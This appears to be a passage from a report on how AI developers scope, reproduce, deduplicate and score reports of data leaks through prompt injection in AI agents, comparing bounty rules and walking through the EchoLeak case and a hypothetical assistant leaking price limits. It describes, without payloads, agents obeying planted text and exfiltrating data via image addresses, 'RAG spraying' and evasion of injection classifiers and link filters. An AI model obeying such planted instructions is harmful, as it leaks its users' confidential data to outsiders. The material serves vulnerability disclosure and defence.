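| Products | AI features in Search, Gemini, Workspace and other products | ChatGPT Agent, its browser and similar agents | Anthropic's infrastructure and code | Copilot used with a personal account |
| Leaks that qualify | Sensitive data leaves without the user's approval | An attacker's text reliably makes a victim's agent leak sensitive information | No separate category for agent leaks | Flaws rated moderate or above that affect someone other than the attacker |
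| Exclusions | Prompt injection as such, jailbreaks, alignment issues | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable impact | "Model content and responses", including jailbreaks | Injection that affects only the attacker; leaks of the system prompt |
| Evidence | A realistic attack and steps to reproduce it | The attack works at least 50% of the time | Reproducible steps and a working demonstration | Works on the latest version; conversation ID supplied |
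| First response | "Promptly" | No time in the announcement | Within three business days | No time on the programme page |
| Payment | Up to $15,000 for a data leak, before bonuses | No sums in the announcement | No reward table in the rules | $250 to $30,000 across all flaws |
| Publication | After reasonable notice to Google | No terms in the announcement | After written confirmation from Anthropic | Under Microsoft's coordinated disclosure policy |

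Microsoft's programme covers the versions of Copilot that people use with personal accounts. An office worker like Marta would more likely use Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook and other office programs. Microsoft ran a separate bounty for that product from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to researchers taking part in a hacking event. A report that neither programme covers may still earn an award under Microsoft's standard award policy, but the researcher has less idea beforehand how much to expect.

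Under its main Copilot programme, Microsoft pays $12,000 for a high-quality report of a critical information disclosure and $4,000 for a low-quality one. It rates severity using a separate table for AI systems. Paying more for better reports makes particular sense for agents, because a careful record of the settings and the conversation can save an engineer days of work.

Microsoft may also refuse to pay for types of flaw if it is already "actively investigating broad mitigations" for them. This is fair, since it keeps the company from paying repeatedly for the same discovery. But almost every agent developer is working on prompt injection in general, so a broad reading could exclude nearly every leak. Anthropic's version is narrower, and researchers can tell from it which work to avoid. The company warns that it is redesigning the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming agent,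 and will probably close reports of ways around those prompts as duplicates if the redesign would fix them.

### How Google excludes injection but pays for leaks

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's AI bug bounty programme on 6 October 2025 in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. Its rules on prompt injection seem contradictory at first. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives an example of a qualifying bug in which an injected prompt summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

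Google can do both because it pays for the result of an attack. If Marta's assistant were one of Google's main products, a researcher could earn a reward for showing that it sent the price limits to an outside server without her approval, but not for showing only that it followed instructions in a hidden paragraph.

Google pays its largest base rewards for what it calls rogue actions, where an attack changes a victim's account or data. OODA Loop's example is an injected prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door.

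| Product tier | Rogue actions | Sensitive data exfiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship: Search, Gemini Apps, core Workspace applications | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| Standard: AI Studio, Jules, other Workspace applications | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Other AI features | Not given by SecurityWeek | $10,000 |

These are the maximum amounts. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* adds that bonuses for quality and novelty could raise a payment to $30,000.

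Google drew this distinction before the 2025 programme. Its October 2023 guidance accepted injections that were invisible to victims and changed their accounts, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session (Google, 2023). The 2025 programme made the rules easier to use by putting rewards for "abuse" and "security" in one table. Google had treated abuse separately because, according to its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, such risks are often inherent to a product's features and don't always have a loophole to close. A leak through an agent can reasonably be called either. One panel now reviews both kinds and pays the higher reward, so researchers don't lose money by choosing the wrong category.

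### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI used to be more reluctant to pay for reports of problems with its models. When Piao and colleagues studied its policy, the company argued that these problems didn't suit a bounty because they were not standalone flaws it could fix directly. Its 2026 programme explicitly includes third-party prompt injection that leaks data, provided the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time".

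The rule makes triage easier. An engineer can usually confirm an attack that works half the time within a few attempts, but might spend an afternoon failing to reproduce one that works 2% of the time. The researcher also knows what to aim for. Without some standard, a person with an automated tool could try thousands of prompts and report the single success as a discovery.

But the success rate is a poor measure of how much harm an attack could do. If an attacker emails a planted instruction to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, and it works on 5% of them, about 50 people lose data. Sending the other 950 messages costs the attacker almost nothing. An attacker targeting one person can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Marta's assistant, which leaked on two attempts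 out of five, would not meet OpenAI's threshold.

The success rate can also change. In the Files API case, Claude stopped following Rehberger's instructions until he reworked them. A researcher who stops refining an attack at 30% may have found a serious way to extract data but written a mediocre prompt. The developer might also update the model while the report is waiting, and push the rate below 50% without blocking that method. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many attempts to make or under what conditions. A handful of attempts can't reliably distinguish a 40% rate from a 60% rate, as the next section explains.

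OpenAI might still accept a report of an injection that fails the 50% test. It considers other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and its security programme accepts reports of unauthorised access to data. It isn't clear whether OpenAI would use either option for such an injection.

The threshold is reasonable for deciding how much to pay, but a poor way to decide whether to investigate. A developer can save its engineers' time by asking for separate evidence of how data could leave the system. In Marta's case, the chat window loads an outside image every time the model writes an image address, which an engineer can confirm in a minute without an injection. A log of even one complete theft then shows that an attacker can use that route, which gives the developer a strong reason to act whatever the attack's success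 rate.

### Permission to test and to publish

A researcher who plants instructions and collects the stolen data could be sued, be prosecuted or lose an account. CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice said in 2022 that it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That decision doesn't stop a company from suing, so researchers also need a safe harbour, which is a promise from the developer not to punish good-faith research.

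Piao and colleagues found such a promise, or safe harbour, in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't. However, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. HackerOne (2026), the platform that runs Anthropic's bounty, has since published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement for testing AI systems that developers can adopt instead of writing their own.

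*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed two commitments for companies, one against legal action and one against closing researchers' accounts. Its most important condition for the legal commitment was that companies should not judge good faith "at the sole discretion" of their own staff, as it found Meta and Anthropic doing. Anthropic's 2026 rules still protect people who act in good faith "in our sole determination", but they add that the company will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows its guidelines, which makes the promise more useful in ordinary cases. In a dispute, however, the company that might sue also decides whether the researcher is protected.

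Account closures are a practical problem because automated abuse systems can flag a prompt injection test as an attack. In its general rules, Google advises researchers to create a separate account for testing, because it can't guarantee that it will restore an account it disables. This is sensible but falls short of the second commitment in the 2024 proposal.

A developer should also check that its rules allow researchers to prove a leak. Anthropic tells researchers not to "exfiltrate, download, or otherwise retain" any data they collect. That makes sense for other people's data, but read literally, it would also forbid the most convincing evidence of this kind of flaw, a file arriving where it shouldn't. The developer could state in its policy that researchers may send invented data between accounts they own. It should also warn them that an agent may use other companies' services, which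 the developer cannot authorise anyone to attack. OpenAI, for instance, requires tests involving MCP connectors to comply with third parties' terms.

Publication rules matter most when the researcher and the developer disagree. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to wait for its written confirmation. Its rules set no deadline for that confirmation and leave unclear whether closing a report counts as permission. A fairer rule would let researchers publish once the developer has rejected a report, or after a fixed period without a reply.

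Under a new policy, Google will automatically disclose reports that are submitted to its main bounty programme on or after 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, and researchers can remain anonymous and suggest edits. Google didn't mention its AI programme in the announcement. Published examples would be especially useful there because researchers have few precedents.

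### A scope clause that doesn't reject leaks

Developers have good reasons to exclude jailbreaks that affect only the user's own session, and Piao and colleagues quote Google's view that preventing every jailbreak "may be completely infeasible". But an exclusion causes problems when it describes how an attack works without specifying whom it harms.

Anthropic's rules exclude "issues related to model content and responses". Every leak in which an agent obeys planted text involves a model's response, so a hurried reviewer could use that phrase to close a report without asking where the data went. Anthropic had to reverse one such decision, on the Files API, more than six months before it published this version of the rules.

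Anthropic's other pages don't clearly cover these leaks either. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical vulnerabilities and gives conventional examples such as SQL injection and misconfigurations. Anthropic also has a model safety bounty, which researchers must apply to join and which refers technical flaws back to that policy. If a leak combines planted text with a badly restricted upload, reviewers in either programme could think it belongs in the other. OpenAI reduces this risk by letting its safety and security teams transfer reports to each other.

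Microsoft's exclusion is better worded because it rejects only injections without a security impact on "users other than the attacker". But a careful researcher tests with two of their own accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim, so the test harms nobody else. The developer therefore has to ask who would lose data in a real attack.

A developer could adapt the following clause:

> We accept reports showing that content from someone other than the user can make our agent give the user's data to a person with no right to it, or change the user's data or account without approval. You may play both attacker and user in a test. The attack may use prompt injection or a jailbreak, and it need not succeed every time. Reports must say how many attempts you made and how many succeeded. Tests may use only invented data and accounts you own. We do not pay for other reports about what the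 model writes, such as jailbreaks that affect only the attacker's own session, but we pass them to our model safety team.

The Files API report qualifies under the first sentence of this wording, before any exclusions. Reports of jailbreaks that produce forbidden text in the attacker's own chat go to the model safety team. So do reports that planted text got past a filter but leaked nothing, although the developer may still want to know about them.

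The clause would bring in more reports than a 50% rule, including some that are hard to confirm. The developer can limit the extra work by closing any report that lacks a count of attempts or a record of the invented data arriving somewhere it shouldn't. It can also pay less for attacks that rarely work. When it closes a report, it should tell the researcher whether it found no vulnerability or found one that the bounty doesn't cover.

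## Reproducing a leak that does not happen every time

Suppose a researcher reports that Marta's assistant sent the price limits to an outside server on two of five attempts. An engineer at the company that makes the assistant follows the same steps five times, and nothing leaks. The researcher may be wrong, or the engineer's test account may have different settings. The company may have updated the model between the two tests. The engineer may also have been unlucky, since an attack that works 40% of the time has about an 8% chance of failing five times in a row.

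An engineer can confirm or rule out most conventional bugs by sending the same request again. When a leak happens only some of the time, nobody can compare the engineer's result with the reporter's unless both recorded exactly what they did.

### What a usable report contains

Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* ask researchers for the product version, any special configuration, steps that work on a fresh install, a proof of concept and an explanation of the impact. For reports about Copilot, Microsoft also wants the conversation ID, which users can get by typing "/id" in the chat. These details help, but neither list includes the number of failed attempts. A fresh install is also a less useful test for an agent, because its behaviour can depend on connected tools and stored memories.

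The table shows what a researcher could send about Marta's assistant.

| Item | Example | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and model version | Web version, with the model name shown in the menu | The phone app may use a different model |
| Date and time | 3 June 2026, 14:10 UTC | To find the session in the logs |
| Settings | All defaults, memory on | A changed setting may explain the leak |
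| Connected tools | Shared drive only | Each tool adds data or a way out |
| Permissions | Test user can read the price file; no approval prompts | To give the engineer's account the same access |
| Planted content | The original quotation file, unaltered | Retyping can lose hidden text |
| User's request | The exact words of the request for a summary | Small changes can alter the result |
| Full trace | The model's output, every tool request and every result | To find where failed attempts stopped |
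| Attempts | Five, each in a new conversation; two leaked | To judge what a failed retest means |
| Proof that data left | Server log containing an invented price | To rule out a leak that the model only described |

Users of a chat product often can't see every tool request, so a report may have to include a conversation ID instead of the full trace. The count of attempts should include those with wordings the researcher gave up on. If someone tried forty wordings and reports only that the last one leaked data in three out of three attempts, the leak is real, but the 100% rate applies only to that wording.

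From 20 October 2026, Microsoft will pay $1,200 for an incomplete report of a critical information disclosure in Copilot, down from $4,000.

### Testing with fake secrets

The attacker's and victim's test accounts should contain no real data. Microsoft asks Copilot researchers to put "MSOBB" in the account name where possible, to identify it as a research account.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, describe a good test design. They gave an agent a made-up secret and tools that only recorded what the agent asked them to send. They ran each attack with a clean web page and a poisoned one. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret after reading the clean page and leaked it after reading the poisoned one. Without the clean run, a tester could blame the planted text for a leak that would have happened anyway.

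For Marta's assistant, the engineer could make a copy of the price file containing invented figures and a unique string of characters, and change the string for each attempt. When a string arrives at the test server, the engineer can tell which attempt sent it. Each attempt should start in a new conversation with the memory cleared, because an earlier refusal or leak could affect the result.

The string that the test searches for should be in the stolen file, not in the injected instruction. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a 2026 paper, an automated test searched the model's answers for text from the injected instruction, so it counted answers as successful attacks when the model had quoted the instruction, almost always to say it was disregarding it.

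Tools that only record the agent's calls are useful for running hundreds of attempts, but they can't prove that data would leave the real product. To prove that, the tester needs to run at least one complete attempt on the real product, using a server they control as the destination for the data.

A bare model and a finished product can give very different results. Rahman and Kim found planted pages that made GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, leak in up to 100% of attempts through its API. The same kinds of page produced no leak in 48 valid attempts on ChatGPT. The researchers couldn't tell whether a different model, a filter or stricter instructions explained the difference. They also looked for the secret only in ChatGPT's replies and didn't try a connected tool. An engineer who tests only the bare model could therefore confirm a leak that the product stops, or miss one that depends on a tool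 only the product has.

### Recording which stage succeeded

For each attempt, the tester should record how far it got through the four stages of a leak.

| Stage | Evidence that it happened | What to check if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text entered the context | The trace contains the hidden paragraph | Whether the assistant opened the right file and kept the hidden text |
| Model obeyed | The model wrote a request for the price file | Whether the file and the way out are open anyway |
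| Tool carried out the request | The tool log shows the file opening | Whether the test account had the victim's permissions |
| Data left | The server log contains the marked string | Whether code blocked the request or the model wrote a faulty address |

If the model refuses to open the price file, the result is easy to misread, because the attempt ends before it tests the file permissions or whether images load. The engineer can test image loading directly by asking the assistant, as its user, to display an image from the test server. If the image loads, data can still get out that way, and a reworded paragraph may succeed where this one failed.

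*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports such records for a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. The mailbox contained invented emails. For each of 461,640 attempts, the organisers recorded separately whether the planted email reached the model, whether it evaded the defences, and whether the model called the email tool with the right destination and content.

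Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, analysed the records. In the contest's first phase, the planted email reached the model in 97.7% of attempts and evaded the defences in 50.6%. The model called the tool in 11.1%, and the whole attack succeeded in 0.8%. The last figure doesn't show how often a real attack would work, because contestants could experiment freely without penalty for failing.

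The contest's records also show why "blocked" is a poor description of a failed attempt. They include what the model did even when a defence had flagged the email. The totals from Hashmi and colleagues imply that the model called the tool in about 10% of attempts across both phases, but that fewer than 2% of attempts both triggered the call and evaded the defences. In most of the attempts where the model called the tool, a defence had therefore caught the email. A developer who recorded only "blocked" would not know that the model had begun to act on the email.

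### How many attempts are enough

You can learn little from a few failed attempts at an attack that rarely works. The table gives the chance of seeing no leak, assuming each attempt is independent and equally likely to succeed.

| True success rate | No leak in 5 attempts | No leak in 20 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8% | Below 0.1% | 6 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 29 |
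| 2% | 90% | 67% | 149 |

If the engineer tries 20 times and nothing leaks, the true rate could still be about 14%, which is the 95% upper bound. An attack with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). Rahman and Kim give 16% for the same result because they use a two-sided interval, which leaves room for error at both ends. Even much longer tests leave some doubt. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports an attack that failed on all 144 task pairs tried against an older Claude model, and the interval for its success rate still extends to 2.6%.

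When some attempts succeed, the Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If p is the observed share of successes, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Seven successes in ten attempts give an interval of about 40% to 89% for the true success rate. The attack may therefore work less than half the time, even though the observed rate of 70% is well above the 50% that OpenAI requires. With 21 successes in 30 attempts, the observed rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 52% to 83%, which is good evidence that the true rate is above half.

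If a developer requires five successes in ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of 60% will fail about 17% of the time. A developer who uses a threshold should therefore fix the number of attempts and decide how to treat borderline results in advance. Otherwise, a researcher could keep testing until a run meets the threshold by chance.

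Independence also matters when a developer estimates an attacker's chances over many messages. If each message has a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 independent messages works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. But messages are often not independent. Suppose the attack works on everyone who has switched on a particular setting and on no one else, and 2% of users have done so. An attacker who sends 100 messages to one randomly chosen person still has only a 2% chance, because all 100 will work or none will. An attacker who writes to 100 randomly chosen people has about an 87% chance. The 87% figure would also be wrong if the developer noticed the first few messages and blocked the rest.

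Attempts may also not be independent because they share the same wording. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one attack and tried each ten times on GPT-4o. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. An engineer who repeated only the 0% version might conclude that the attack never works, but an attacker who tried three of the five versions at random would have had about a 96% chance of finding one that worked. Engineers should try new wordings in some of their attempts and record the results for each wording separately.

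Conditions can also differ between batches of tests. When Rahman and Kim ran the same set of attacks twice on GPT-4o, 51 of 160 attempts (32%) succeeded in one run and 64 of 160 (40%) in the other. They warn that a Wilson interval accounts only for random sampling variation, not differences between runs.

A developer also has to choose how to summarise repeated trials. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts a test case as a success if any of several attempts works, which is suitable for testing whether a leak is possible. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) estimates how likely an agent is to succeed in every one of several trials, a stricter test of reliability. By that measure, an assistant that kept its user's data safe in 18 of 20 trials would have only about a 55% chance of keeping it safe in five trials in a row.

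### When the model changes before the test

Developers can update a model without announcing it, so an engineer who starts work a week after the report may be testing a different model from the one the researcher used.

The date and conversation ID should let the engineer find out which model version handled the original session. If the company still has that version, the engineer can run the same test on it and the current one. A leak that appears only on the old version suggests that the update made the attack's wording less effective, but data may still be able to leave by the same route.

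Microsoft requires a reported Copilot flaw to work on the latest version. For an agent leak, this rule could exclude a report because an unrelated model update stopped the specific injected text from working, even though the next update could make it work again. The rule would make sense for SQL injection, where a patch may have removed the cause.

If the old model is no longer available, the developer probably can't tell from a few more attempts whether anything changed. An attack whose success rate stayed at 40% could produce two leaks in five attempts before the update and none in five afterwards. Testing the image loading and file access directly is quicker. If both still work, the developer should keep the report open and note that the original wording didn't succeed on the new model.

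### Which reports are duplicates

When several people report the same issue, Microsoft pays for the first eligible report and may pay something for a later one that adds new information. With agent leaks, it is often hard to say what counts as the same issue.

The most reliable way to tell whether two leaks have the same root cause is to check whether one change to the product would stop both. This test also matches the CVE rules on vulnerabilities that a developer can fix independently. The wording of the attack is a poor guide. As Thacker's email example showed, nearly identical injections can cause leaks that need different fixes, while a hundred rewordings that all use the same image route may need only one. Comparing channels works better than comparing wording, but two leaks through images can still come from separate pieces of code.

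| New report compared with an open one | Provisional decision |
|---|---|
| Different wording, same channel and code | Duplicate; keep the wording for later tests |
| Same wording, different channel | Separate reports |
| Same type of channel, different code | Separate reports |
| Different channels, one shared fault in the code | Link them and test both after the fix |

Decisions about whether a report is a duplicate are provisional because the engineer may not know the root cause at triage. "The model followed injected instructions" is too broad to count as a root cause, since it would make nearly every agent leak a duplicate of the first. Before closing a later report, the developer should copy its evidence into the original, because the later report may contain a clearer trace or a wording that works more often. A second discovery also suggests that an attacker could find the leak, which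 is a reason to fix it sooner.

### AI-written reports and the load on triage

This care takes time that many teams don't have. The CVE Program's forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery, held on 30 July 2026, drew more than 700 registrants from 70 countries. In written answers, some participants described at least ten times as many reports as before. They complained of duplicates, false positives and bugs with no demonstrated effect on security, and named triage as the main bottleneck. Several said that obviously bad AI-written reports are becoming rarer, but that incorrect ones now often look professional.

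The organisers treated the survey as a trial run, and it covered vulnerability reports in general, not just agent leaks. A minority of participants had noticed no meaningful change, and others said AI helped them reproduce issues and draft records.

Speakers at the forum proposed ways to reduce the load. Stig Palmquist, from an open-source software archive, asked for the minimum detail needed to understand and reproduce a flaw, with a proof of concept, tests and a proposed patch where possible. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA wanted researchers to confirm findings before submitting them. Jessy Ayala of the University of California, Irvine, described MINT, a triage system still in development. It checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, assesses the report's quality and severity, and writes a summary for a person to review.

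The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial for AI companies that find flaws in other suppliers' software. It requires reproducible evidence, human validation and a check for duplicates.

Strictly requiring reproducible evidence could exclude genuine agent leaks, because the best available evidence may be two successes in five attempts. A researcher can meet both Palmquist's request for brevity and the need for a full trace by attaching the trace to a one-page summary. The developer can then use MINT's first step by checking that the conversation ID exists and that the string in the researcher's server log matches the fake secret in the trace.

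Developers should be careful about using AI for this work because a report about an injection normally has a working injection attached, and Galinkin warned that attackers can manipulate models used in triage. If their triage agent can read the bug tracker and send messages, opening the attachment could cause a second leak. To avoid this, a person can extract the planted file and open it only in the test environment.

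### Closing a report as "not reproducible"

A developer that can't reproduce a leak still has to decide what to do with the report. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes a report that OpenAI's bounty programme closed too soon. He was using ChatGPT normally when it produced what looked like another person's medical information. Although his title mentions prompt injection, he writes that nobody had planted any instructions. His first report came back as "Not reproducible", and reviewers marked a follow-up as a duplicate.

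After Uzonyi filed another report, reviewers reopened the case because a wider internal review had confirmed a technical problem that occurred "only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the problem and paid him $2,000, and the report received the highest priority rating. Most of this comes from Uzonyi's own account, which is inconsistent about whether OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user.

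Uzonyi recommends that someone with access to internal logs check any report of another person's data before closing it. This is sound advice even if he was wrong about whose data he saw. He also reasonably argues that detailed, consistent personal data should prompt such a check, but detail alone doesn't prove a leak, because a model can invent a convincing medical record.

The assistant company's logs may record only part of an injection leak. If Marta's browser requests an image from the attacker's server, the request doesn't pass through the company's systems. The company may still find the image address, which contains the price limits, in the saved text of the model's answer.

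"Not reproducible" is a misleading label for 20 failed attempts. The developer could send the researcher a reply like this:

> We ran your test 20 times on 10 June with the current model and saw no leak. The model refused to open the file every time. The chat window still loads images from outside servers, so we are treating that as an open problem. Please send any further traces you have.

The researcher can see from this reply what the engineer tested and what might be worth trying next. The developer should close the report only after checking the logs, matching the researcher's settings and testing each suspected channel directly.

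Researchers also need a way to return with new evidence. Microsoft allows one re-review if the researcher asks within 30 days of a decision, and may suspend people who repeatedly resubmit the same issue. These limits protect its staff from repeated arguments, but they work badly for intermittent leaks. A model update 40 days after the decision could make the attack work again, and a fair policy would accept a trace from the updated model at any time.

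## Scoring how severe the leak is

Once an engineer has confirmed the leak through Marta's assistant, the company has to decide how serious it is. Companies usually do this with a CVSS score, which lets customers compare the leak with flaws in their other software. For agent leaks, the score depends heavily on a few questions that reasonable people answer differently. In 2025 Microsoft gave a leak in its office assistant a critical score of 9.3, and the NVD gave it 7.5.

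### How eight answers become a score

FIRST, the US non-profit that owns CVSS, bases a version 3.1 score on eight properties of a flaw. The analyst picks one of a few fixed answers for each property, and most answers have a numerical value. The table shows the answers for Marta's leak. The rows for user interaction, scope and integrity each give two answers because analysts could disagree about them.

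| Property | What the analyst asks | Answer for Marta's leak | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | How close must the attacker be? | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction | Must someone else take part? | Required or None | 0.62 or 0.85 |
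| Scope | Does the harm reach something under a separate system of access control? | Unchanged or Changed | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality | How much secret information is lost? | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity | Can the attacker alter data? | None or Low | 0 or 0.22 |
| Availability | Does the product stop working? | None | 0 |

The first four numbers give the exploitability. If the leak requires user interaction, it is:

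8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 2.84

The last three give the combined loss:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

With an unchanged scope, the impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Exploitability and impact add up to 6.43. CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 6.5. If the analyst decides the leak needs no user interaction, exploitability rises to 3.89 and the score to 7.5.

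A changed scope has its own formula for impact:

7.52 × (0.56 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.56 − 0.02)^15 ≈ 3.99

The analyst adds the exploitability to the impact and multiplies the total by 1.08. A low integrity loss raises the combined loss from 0.56 to about 0.66, which increases the impact again.

| User interaction | Scope | Integrity loss | Before rounding | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
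| Required | Unchanged | None | 6.43 | 6.5 | Medium |
| None | Unchanged | None | 7.48 | 7.5 | High |
| None | Changed | None | 8.51 | 8.6 | High |
| None | Changed | Low | 9.29 | 9.3 | Critical |

The supplier steals the same file in all four rows.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* recommends Network as the attack vector when the attacker needs a network connection to collect the stolen data, as in Marta's leak, even if the attack starts on the victim's own machine. An analyst might choose Local because the attack arrives in a document, and the guide does recommend Local when a browser saves a malicious document and a separate office program opens it. Choosing Local would reduce the score from 6.5 to 5.5.

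Confidentiality loss can be rated High even when only some restricted information leaks, if the harm is direct and serious, as it would be when a supplier learns a customer's price limits. If the assistant had leaked only Marta's name and home city, the rating would probably be Low, and the score would be 4.3 instead of 6.5.

### Is an ordinary question "user interaction"?

The assistant opened the quotation only because Marta asked for a summary. Under CVSS version 3.1, User Interaction is Required if a user must "take some action" before the attack can succeed. FIRST contrasts this with an attack that works solely at the attacker's will.

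The argument for None is that Marta only used the product as intended. She didn't follow a strange link or dismiss a warning, and an attacker can safely assume that people with an office assistant will use it. On this view, her request doesn't count as "interaction" with the attack, just as owning a mailbox doesn't.

This is a sensible view of the danger, but it doesn't fit the definition well, because under the definition it doesn't matter whether the user's action was unusual or careless. "Required" is the better answer for an assistant that waits for a request. "None" suits an agent that reads each incoming email automatically, like the one in the Zenity case that turned support messages into tickets. Oddly, though, the strict reading takes a full point off the score for Marta's leak because of an action that gave her no protection.

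### Does the leak change scope?

Scope changes when the flawed component and the harmed component fall under different security authorities, meaning different systems for deciding who may use what. Here the flawed component is the assistant and the harmed one is the shared drive. The data leaving the company doesn't in itself change the scope, because the attacker's server isn't harmed.

The drive has its own permissions, which is a reason to score scope as Changed. However, the firm had already allowed the assistant to read the drive on Marta's behalf. FIRST gives the example of an application that is allowed to use resources across a trust boundary and lets an attacker reach some that they shouldn't. FIRST scores scope as Unchanged in that case because a valid path across the boundary already existed. It also usually treats SQL injection as Unchanged if the website and the database share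 credentials.

Scope is better scored as Unchanged for Marta's leak, although an analyst could argue for Changed because her browser sends the image request. The guide counts a flaw in a web application as a scope change when it harms the user's browser, as in cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs on someone else's page. But Marta's browser only carries the data out, and the loss is on the drive. Changed would be right if the assistant broke out of a sandbox and read files that nobody had connected to it.

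The integrity score should depend on the evidence. An attacker who controls the model's instructions may also be able to falsify its answer to Marta, which would justify Low. A stolen file alone doesn't show that the attacker can do this, and analysts are supposed to score outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using its user's emails, documents and chats. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), security researchers at Aim Labs reported in January 2025 that an outsider could steal this data by sending an email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and it is tracked as CVE-2025-32711.

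The email contained instructions for Copilot, and the victim didn't have to open it. It stayed in the mailbox until the victim asked Copilot something and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant material. Techworm describes how an attacker could make retrieval more likely with what Aim Labs called "RAG spraying" (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents before answering). The attacker would send one long email that Copilot would split into chunks, or several emails, each written to match a question the victim was likely to ask.

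Once Copilot had retrieved the text, it followed the instructions, picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the web address of an image. The image loaded automatically, so the data left without a click. The attack had to defeat several defences in a row. According to Reddy and Gujral in *EchoLeak*, these included a classifier that Microsoft had built to detect injected prompts and a feature that removed suspicious links from answers.

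Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, as Information Security Buzz reports, and published the CVE record on 11 June 2025. It said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Willison describes the attack, which became famous as the first "zero-click" attack on an AI assistant, as an extended version of a data theft method that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products.

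GCVE (2025) reproduces the record with both official scores. Microsoft and the NVD both rated the flaw as a network attack with low complexity, no privileges or user interaction required, and high confidentiality loss. Microsoft also selected a changed scope and a low integrity loss, which fully explains why its score was 9.3 and the NVD's was 7.5. The change log in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the NVD added its score on 10 July, a month after publication. The record contains no reasons for either set of ratings.

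The NVD's score is easier to defend. Microsoft designed Copilot to read the user's mail and files, so a valid path to them existed, and the published description mentions only disclosure of information. Both organisations may have interpreted user interaction too loosely in choosing None. The attack was "zero-click" because the user didn't have to click a link, but it worked only once the user asked Copilot a question. If asking that question counts as user interaction, EchoLeak would score 6.5.

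That label would be odd for a flaw that let an outsider steal confidential documents by email. Microsoft was right to treat EchoLeak as urgent, but a company can do that without stretching the CVSS definitions.

### Comparing EchoLeak with other scores

A CVSS score should come with its vector, a line of abbreviations that records the eight answers behind it. Without the vector, readers can't tell which answers gave Comment and Control, a 2026 agent leak, its score of 9.4. The scores below all match their vectors under the version 3.1 formula. In every case, the attack works over a network, has low complexity and requires no privileges, and it causes a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability.

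| Case | User interaction | Scope | Integrity loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, scored by Microsoft | None | Changed | Low | 9.3 |
| CVE-2025-59252, another Microsoft 365 Copilot leak | None | Changed | Low | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak, scored by the NVD | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
| A web server that reveals its administrator's password, a FIRST example | None | Unchanged | None | 7.5 |
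| Marta's leak, on the strict reading | Required | Unchanged | None | 6.5 |

STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes the second case only as command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information. The flaw's CVSS vector is identical to EchoLeak's. The public description is too short to tell whether the two flaws were alike or Microsoft uses a standard set of ratings for Copilot leaks.

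In the password example from the version 3.1 guide, FIRST counts only the loss of confidentiality. The attacker might later log in as the administrator, but the analyst doesn't know that the attacker has anywhere to log in. By the same reasoning, an analyst scoring an agent leak would not include a low integrity loss unless the researcher had demonstrated one.

### What version 4.0 changes

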